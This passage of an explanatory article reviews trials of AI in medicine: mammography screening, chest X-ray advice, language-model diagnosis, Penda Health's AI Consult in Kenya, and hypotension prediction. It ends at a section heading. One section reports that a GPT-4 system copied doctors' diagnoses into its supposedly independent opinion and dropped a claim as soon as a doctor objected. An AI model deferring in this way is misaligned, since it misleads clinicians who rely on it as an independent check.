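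The types of cancer found are mostly reassuring on this point. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists using AI did not find more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. Researchers do not yet know whether fewer women will die.

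### The missing AI-only group

MASAI shows augmentation, because radiologists with AI detected more cancers than radiologists without it and raised about as many false alarms. The AI also greatly reduced radiologists' workload. The trial can't show complementarity, because it had no group of women whom the AI screened alone.

The counts by risk score give some indication of how the program would have done if it had chosen whom to recall. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, radiologists recalled 861 and found 244 cancers. If the program had recalled the 861 women with the highest scores, all of them would have been among the 2,875 who scored 10. Radiologists found 208 cancers in that group, so the program could have found 244 only if they had overlooked at least 36 others there. They may have overlooked some, since only the women they recalled had further tests.

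Studies of stored mammograms can measure how well the program performs by itself. For example, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a retrospective study from 2023, used the same version of Transpara. But these studies can't show how radiologists would have behaved after seeing its scores.

The same counts could support letting the program clear low-scoring scans alone. Among scans scored 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, about one per 5,000 scans and 2.5% of the total. Skipping those readings would have cut the AI group's remaining work by about two thirds.

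However, six is a minimum. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully. Lång and colleagues also cite earlier work in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 on the same version of the program, although some of the lower-scoring tumours may have been invisible to any reader. The program also did not take symptoms into account. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom radiologists recalled, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A screening programme could handle these broken-leg cases by sending every woman with symptoms to a radiologist, whatever her score.

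MASAI's results also depend on the people who took part. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience, and all the reading took place at one unit. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on the program too much over time. A contested study of endoscopists has since added to this concern. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell after they had used it routinely. Transpara 1.7.0 was already in use in 2021, so current software may perform better than it did in MASAI. Lång and colleagues are keeping the mammograms to test newer programs against the known outcomes.

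### A safety net and a separate reader

Germany's PRAIM study kept both human readers and gave the AI a narrower role. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. The software labelled scans that it classified as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. This safety net resembles the arrangement that Peng and colleagues' theorem does not rule out, in which one member decides and the other steps in only for obvious mistakes. However, the German radiologists could dismiss the alert.

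In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women with AI support, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. However, radiologists chose whether to use the AI rather than being assigned to it at random, and their choice could have depended on the scan. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, which protects less well against bias than MASAI's random assignment. Like MASAI, PRAIM had no AI-only group.

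An earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, which Hernström and colleagues compare with their own, used AI as a separate reader. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with the AI found 261, the AI as the only first reader found 246, and all three together found 269. But two radiologists still met to review the scans that the AI flagged, so the "AI alone" result includes human judgment. Cancer counts alone also can't show that radiologists and AI complement each other, since any additional reader who flags more women will tend to find more cancers and may also raise more false alarms.

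A 2022 retrospective analysis by Leibig and colleagues provides better evidence that radiologists and AI can complement each other in breast screening. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that the analysis showed combining the strengths of both gave better diagnostic performance than either achieved alone.

### Chest X-rays with and without advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested the pure advice arrangement in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first published as a working paper in 2023). They had 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, diagnose cases drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding, using only the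 image.

The researchers showed radiologists X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can help radiologists interpret an ambiguous image. For example, an opaque patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more likely.

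In the largest part of the experiment, 159 radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same case twice. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without AI and then with it. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

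Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists. The main results concern two broad findings, opacity in the lungs and abnormality of the heart and central chest.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85, which means that it gave a randomly chosen case with the finding a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it 85% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's estimate would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained some information that the AI's predictions did not.

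Yet radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved 18% closer to the AI but, on average, no closer to the specialists. The experiment therefore found neither augmentation nor complementarity on average. The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts, though this may be partly because the specialists had read the same history. Agarwal and colleagues obtained similar results with several other standards, including one built from the other participants' answers.

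The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Predictions that confidently ruled out a finding helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a finding out. With AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. Radiologists could have ignored the uninformative predictions, so they must have made mistakes in combining the AI's predictions with their own judgments.

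### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the combination with a formula in log-odds. The odds of an illness are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she doesn't. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets us add independent pieces of evidence.

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log-odds before seeing the AI)

Someone who reasons perfectly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to her own knowledge. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (estimated b = 0.26, d = 0.88), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* builds its theory around this second mistake, which it calls correlation neglect.

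An invented example shows how this second error can harm a decision. Of 1,000 patients, 200 (20%) have pneumonia. The radiologist notices only whether the lung has a shadow, while the model also measures the shadow's shape.

| Radiologist sees | Model's estimate | Patients | Patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| Shadow | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| No shadow | 12.5% | 800 | 100 |

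Half of the 200 patients with a shadow are ill, so a radiologist who sees a shadow rightly estimates a 50% chance of illness. Suppose the model's estimate is 30%. Of the 100 patients with both a shadow and a model estimate of 30%, 30 are ill, so she should lower her estimate to 30%.

But 30% is higher than the average patient's 20% risk, and she may take it as a further sign of illness. The average patient's odds of being ill are 1 to 4, while a 30% risk means odds of 3 to 7, about 1.7 times as high. If she treats this as separate evidence, she multiplies her own odds of 1 to 1 by 1.7 and gets a probability of 63%. The model's estimate was above average only because the model had detected the same shadow, so she has counted the shadow twice. If she treats everyone she judges more likely to be ill than healthy, she will treat all 100 of these patients, 70 of whom are healthy.

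Giving the model little weight reduces this error but doesn't correct the decision. With the b of 0.26 estimated for the real radiologists, she would end at about 53%, still above 50%. If she had given the model the same low weight but counted the shadow only once, she would have ended at about 45% and made the better decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's prediction can make people worse off if they double-count, but not if their only mistake is giving it too little weight.

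The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. A model with only automation neglect can't reproduce this pattern. The explanation is less certain than the measured effects of the advice. The researchers had to infer what each radiologist noticed in the image from the estimates given without AI, and they had not registered this comparison of models in advance.

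### Sending each scan to the AI or to a person

If advice can make a radiologist worse, a hospital might do better to withhold it. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for every level of the AI's prediction: the AI decides, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the AI's help. They chose the option with the lowest total cost, which they calculated as

cost = m × (diagnostic errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

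The cost assigned to missing a finding is m, and the costs of other errors are set in proportion to it. The AI's time is treated as free. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, this rule would leave a case to the AI when its prediction was confident and give all other cases to a radiologist with AI help. With the real radiologists, it sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI. This is deferral, with each case assigned according to the AI's prediction.

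The argument for sharing out cases is strong for the radiologists and the model that Agarwal and colleagues tested, but a hospital would face practical problems. The rule assigns single findings, while a radiologist reads whole scans. If the AI decides whether a scan shows lung opacity but someone must still check the image for a broken rib, the hospital saves little time. The rule was also trained on agreement with specialists rather than on what happened to patients. And a radiologist who knows that the AI has removed the easy cases may read the remaining ones differently.

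The argument for splitting cases between radiologists and the AI also weakens if radiologists can learn to use its advice better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined its advice with their own reading. In their data, experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who gained from the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a later analysis of the experiment, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. Feedback on their own errors might help radiologists more than lessons about the AI, though nobody in the experiment received such training.

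Changing the form of the advice may also help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 written cases with images. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without advice. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

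An explanation of this kind lists the findings behind the advice, which could help a radiologist notice that she has already taken them into account. Spitzer and colleagues did not test that. GPT-4 was also more accurate in their comparison when it explained its steps (right in 80% of the cases) than when it gave only the diagnosis (75%). That difference of one case in 20 could account for much of the 7.2-point gap between those two groups of radiologists.

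Experiments may also miss how people adapt to a tool they use every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* examined radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs of real patients. Their agreement with the AI changed over time and differed persistently between radiologists. A hospital that decides how to divide the work based on the first month may have to revise that decision later.

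Other researchers have tried to find the scans where a person is worth consulting. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading chest X-ray models on 500 scans. The models were competitive with the radiologists overall, but the paper offers a method for identifying groups of scans on which human judgment still improves the prediction. The radiologists saw only the images and might have added more with access to the clinical history.

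Two members of the original team have since tested a way to decide in advance how to split cases between people and AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) used fact-checking instead of radiology, because untrained people can do it and the correct answers are known. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability that GPT-4o had assigned to them. The researchers measured V(x), the share of human decisions that are correct when the AI gives a probability of x. Following the AI without human input is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If the AI is 95% sure and people who see this are right only 90% of the time, the system should decide without them. If the AI is 55% sure and people are right 70% of the time, they should get the case.

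The researchers used these measurements to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tested all five on people. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability in the uncertain cases made no detectable difference. When people had to make every decision, showing them the probability did help, and a simple signal of "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" worked about as well as the exact number. As in radiology, most of the benefit came from deciding whether the AI or a person should judge each case.

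The participants also gave the AI's predictions too little influence, but for a different reason. They responded about correctly to the AI's information but were overconfident in their own. This makes it doubtful that people always give AI information as little weight as the radiologists did.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They reused the V(x) measured with GPT-4o and tested no new participants, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they had to the older one's. A hospital would have to measure V(x) for its own radiologists, because the fact-checkers' judgments were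 only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20 after accounting for whether the statement was true), whereas a radiologist and a model looking at the same X-ray share much of their evidence.

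## Language models and doctors: from written cases to Kenyan clinics

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment received a probability for each finding, whereas a language model can read a whole written case, propose several diagnoses, give reasons for them and answer questions, so doctors have more ways to combine its answers with their own judgment. Most trials have used written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts, but two large studies in Kenya tested a model in working clinics.

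### Adding a chatbot to the usual references

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal references, such as Google and medical databases, and had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4.

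The doctors' median score was 76% when they could consult GPT-4 and 74% when they could not. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

GPT-4's 92% is a score on a 19-point scale, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. Fifteen of the points were for listing possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, and only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. This scale favors a model that fills in every box over a doctor who leaves some blank under time pressure. The 92% also comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. GPT-4's lead over the doctors who worked without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

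Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may not have known how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts and always gave it the full case, while the doctors decided for themselves what to ask. Doctors who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the others gained nothing, but the groups were so small that this could be chance. Some doctors may also have kept their first impression and rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it, as the radiologists reading knee scans often did. The researchers did not test these explanations in the trial.

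### A conversation with fixed steps

Several of the same researchers then built the instructions into the system. They did not retrain GPT-4, but wrote a long set of instructions for how it should handle each case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 other doctors used this customised version in December 2024 and January 2025, with the same cases and scoring scale as before.

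Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's opinion first. They pasted in the case, read the five diagnoses and seven next steps the AI proposed, and then wrote their own answers. The other 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted in the case and their answers. The system could produce a table showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. Doctors who had answered first were meant to see this table straight away, and the others could ask for it. All the doctors could discuss the case with the AI before submitting their final answers.

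| Who answered | Average score | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% | 146 |
| The same doctors after seeing the AI's opinion | 82% | 146 |
| Other doctors, who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

The AI's average of 87% is the figure to compare with the others in the table, but its median of 89.5%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 90%, is the one to compare with GPT-4's 92% in the earlier trial.

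The doctors scored higher with the AI than without it, but the AI alone scored highest. With only 30 answers, the trial could not establish that the AI was better than the doctors who used it. Whether doctors saw the AI's opinion first or second made no detectable difference to their total score, but the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. Anchoring on the AI may have helped them, because it was usually right on these cases.

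The evidence of a benefit is stronger for showing the AI's opinion first than for showing it second. The 75% comes from the answers one group of doctors gave before seeing the AI's opinion. It can be compared with the 85% from a separate group because doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups. The 82% comes from the same doctors as the 75%, after they saw the AI's opinion, so part of their gain may come from taking a second look at the case, as with the endoscopists earlier.

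Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because the unaided doctors and the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but their trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Their doctors also had more practice with generative AI, which 39% used at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12 (8%). Trials covered later measure this kind of harm more directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. The system also made mistakes. It left out the comparison table in 10% of the cases where the doctor had answered first. In one case it labeled a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) a fever, then retracted this as soon as the doctor objected.

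### When the model anchors on the doctor

That readiness to agree also affected the AI's supposedly independent opinion. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues checked 29 instances in which the AI received those answers along with the case, and in 14 of them (48%) its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. In 29 matched instances where it received only the case, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses just once (3%). The sample covered only two of the six written cases, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

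A language model produces each word from everything in its input, so an instruction to ignore the doctor's answer doesn't remove that answer from the calculation. Everett and colleagues also point to training, in which people rate sample responses and tend to prefer those that agree with them, so the model learns to agree more often.

When a doctor sees all three of her diagnoses in the AI's list, she may feel that a second expert has confirmed them, even though the AI partly copied them from her. This copying raises the error correlation ρ, so the doctor and the AI can correct each other in fewer cases. Developers could avoid it by sending the model the case without the doctor's answer, then combining the two opinions.

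### Why independent opinions can be pooled

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested what happens when doctors and language models diagnose cases independently. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of doctors' diagnoses from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They gave the same cases to five language models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral Large. The doctors and the models did not see each other's answers, and a formula combined their lists.

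The formula first translates every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for the same disease count as one. Each diagnosis then collects points from everyone who listed it:

points from one member = w × 1/r

Here r is the position of the diagnosis on that member's list and w is a weight based on the member's accuracy on other cases. All doctors shared one weight, and each model had its own. An invented case with three equally reliable members (w = 1) shows how the points add up.

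| Diagnosis | Doctor | First model | Second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pericarditis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three ranked pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, second, and each ranked a different diagnosis first, so pulmonary embolism ranks first when their lists are combined. Deferring to any one of them could not have produced this result.

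The method depends on members giving different answers when they are wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, two members who are both wrong must give the same answer. An open diagnosis can be wrong in far more ways, and the vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first. Two models shared a wrong answer more often, so adding a doctor to a model makes the errors more varied than adding a second model does.

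Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. But combining any model's list of diagnoses with a single doctor's list was more accurate than using either alone, a result known as complementarity. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual doctors had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. The models listed the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that an individual doctor had missed.

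This doesn't contradict the theorem by Peng and colleagues, who proved only that no such formula is safe in every setting. The gain in ordinary practice may well be smaller, because the platform's editors tend to choose instructive cases over the simple ones that doctors mostly see. A hospital would also have to decide how to use the combined list. If a doctor reads it before making the final decision, she can misuse it like any other advice, and Zöller and colleagues did not test that step.

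In *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*, Lam and colleagues (2025) showed language models' diagnoses to doctors and doctors' diagnoses to the models, using 35 difficult case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident doctors, who are still in specialist training, became more accurate after reading a list of diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models tested. The models put the correct diagnosis first more often when given a pooled list from several doctors, but a single doctor's list sometimes helped and sometimes made their performance worse.

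Lam and colleagues' results fit the anchoring that Everett and colleagues found. A model that tends to follow the answers in its input will repeat one doctor's mistake, but a list from several doctors is more likely to include the right answer. Lam and colleagues' study had only 35 cases and no senior doctors, so it can't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

### Faster and more confident

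Certification as a medical product has not guaranteed better results. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators cleared for medical use in March 2025. The trial had 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, work through three published cases of rheumatic disease.

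Doctors using Prof. Valmed ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for doctors without it. Prof. Valmed's own first choice was also correct in 33.3% of cases, so doctors had little to gain by following it. Doctors using it included the correct diagnosis among their three candidates more often (49.2% versus 39.2%), but this difference could be due to chance. There were only three cases, so one unusually hard case could change the result considerably.

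In the trial, doctors who relied on their usual methods did just as well as those in the AI group, who were right 22% of the time before they consulted Prof. Valmed and 33% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison of the AI group alone could make the AI seem responsible for that increase.

Two other effects were clearer. Doctors with Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. They also became overconfident, with their average confidence rising from 39% to 57% while their accuracy reached only 33%. A doctor who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may order fewer tests and take longer to notice that the treatment isn't working, which could waste far more time than the two minutes saved.

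Combined results from many trials suggest a small benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, in which those with a language model did better by 0.20 standard deviations. Goh and colleagues planned their trial expecting a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the benefit on their scale would be about 3 points, which their trial was too small to detect. The meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving, although only three studies had measured time.

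Doctors may benefit most from AI help with the diseases they know least about. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians improved most on diseases with an incidence below one in 100,000, where they had done worst on their own. Some also abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on all of these decisions. Its consultations are run by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. They see patients ranging from infants with fevers to adults with high blood pressure, often with no senior doctor to ask.

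*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the examination notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of Kenyan guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of good responses. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

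A green tick means that the model has found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning appears when, for example, she has prescribed an antibiotic that the patient doesn't need. She must acknowledge the warning before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. Clinicians had to press a button to consult the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The developers then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made the rules less strict.

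AI Consult resembles a second check, because the clinician commits to an answer before the AI comments. But the check isn't independent, because the AI works from her notes and diagnosis, and its answer might be biased towards them, as GPT-4's was in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If a child has a stiff neck that the clinician doesn't check for, the AI can at best remind her to look.

### Two studies of the same tool

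Penda tested AI Consult twice in 2025, each time giving access to randomly chosen clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the second study.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Clinicians with and without AI Consult | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
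| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main measure | Errors visible in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Funding | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

In the first study, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. (The reported total of 39,849 visits seems to be an error, since the two groups add up to 39,579.) The published figures imply that AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. These rates are high partly because the standard was strict, and the raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

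These improvements date from March and April 2025. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, they often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then sent experienced colleagues to coach them and told each clinician how often they left a warning unresolved compared with others. Their share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among the other clinicians, whose notes the software checked without showing them the result.

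Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer initial red warnings. The share of their visits with one fell from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed in the other group. This suggests that they were learning from the tool. But they may partly have learned how to write notes that avoid warnings, and the study didn't test how they performed without the tool.

About a week after the visit, Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt. Among those who answered the phone, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. Visits took a median of 16 minutes when clinicians had AI Consult and 13 minutes when they did not.

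The main measure in the second study was patients' health, specifically whether treatment failed. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers phoned the patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

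Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 without it. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one large clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no reliable benefit for patients, but it could not rule out a useful benefit.

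### Why better decisions might not show in 14 days

Most people who visit a primary care clinic have minor illnesses and recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is a treatment error, but the cold still goes away. So many of the errors raters find in the notes never lead to treatment failures. Some treatment failures also have little to do with the clinician's decision, for instance when a patient can't afford the medicine.

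The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would require the AI to prevent half of all failures. If wrong decisions caused half of the failures and AI Consult prevented 13% of those, it would prevent about six failures in a group with 94. Chance alone typically makes two groups of this size differ by about 14 failures. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on serious outcomes such as hospital admissions and deaths might take more than 100,000 patients.

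Some benefits would also come later, since treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years. However, clinicians with AI Consult did not diagnose high blood pressure more often in this trial (4.7% of the relevant patients, against 5.5% without AI), so there is no sign of that later benefit.

Patients' own reports can also be a misleading measure of care, because people who expect an antibiotic may be dissatisfied when a clinician rightly refuses one. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A tool that improves prescribing could therefore increase the share of patients who seek care elsewhere, which would make the tool look harmful.

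Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the decisions. In the second study, the panel reviewed 2,000 visits and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. But the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the AI's writing. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with language models produced better documentation, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

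The trial's data show little change in actual treatment. Feverish patients in both groups were about equally likely to receive antibiotics, and correct antibiotic use did not differ detectably. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about four cents. This suggests that some prescribing decisions changed, perhaps towards cheaper drugs, but the change was much smaller than the improvement in the notes.

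Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response justified in only 28.4%. In some cases the clinicians probably knew something relevant that the model didn't, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

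Finally, the tool's effect may be larger than the measured difference between the groups. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and had used automatic reminders for years, so its clinicians had less room to improve than those elsewhere. Clinicians with and without AI Consult also worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. One clinician in the first study reported that better note-taking had spread to colleagues who didn't have the tool.

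### GPT-4o and its successors

Most of these results come from old models. Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues used versions of GPT-4, Zöller and colleagues used models from early 2024 or before, and both Penda studies used GPT-4o. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because models that reason at length before answering would have responded too late to be useful. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft has built a diagnostic system that also chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order.

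Stronger models probably make complementarity harder to achieve on written cases. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, adding a doctor's opinion helped the best model least and the worst model most. Doctors may therefore improve a 2026 model less than they improved the five models tested.

A better model would do little to stop clinicians from ignoring good warnings, which requires the kind of coaching that Penda provided in March 2025. But GPT-4o also missed many problems. The physicians in the first study found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's final response to the diagnosis was green. A better model could catch some of these errors if the clinician had recorded the evidence.

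## Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Clinicians at Penda's clinics could read a red warning before deciding on treatment, but an anaesthetist has to decide how to respond to a warning while treating a patient whose condition is changing. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program from 2018, provides such warnings by estimating whether a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low (hypotension). Researchers have tested it in more than ten randomised trials, so it is a good case for studying whether an early prediction helps a busy expert.

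### Why low pressure is hard to prevent

Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Anaesthetists usually try to keep it at 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) or higher so that enough blood reaches the kidneys, heart and brain. Patients whose pressure falls below this level during surgery have more kidney and heart injuries afterwards and die more often. Low pressure may not cause all of this harm, since sicker patients are more likely to have both low pressure and complications.

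Low pressure is also common. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 91 patients in Amsterdam, most of whom had major abdominal operations. Eighty of them had at least one episode, and half of the patients spent about 15 minutes or more below 65 mmHg. Pressure can fall because anaesthetic drugs relax the blood vessels, because the patient bleeds, or because the surgeon presses on a large vein. Each cause needs a different response, so the anaesthetist has to notice the fall and work out its cause.

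She does this while managing a ventilator, infusion pumps, several monitors and an electronic record. *The Cognitive Transaction* (Warner, Stucky and colleagues, 2026) argues that in a critical moment she has practically no time to reflect or consult anyone. The surgeon may ask her to tilt the table just as a pump alarm sounds and blood pressure starts to drop. The paper also contrasts an oxygen reading of 88%, which describes the patient's present state and which she can check, with a predicted risk of 0.73, which describes something that may never happen and which she can't check against anything in the room.

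### From a pressure wave to a treatment

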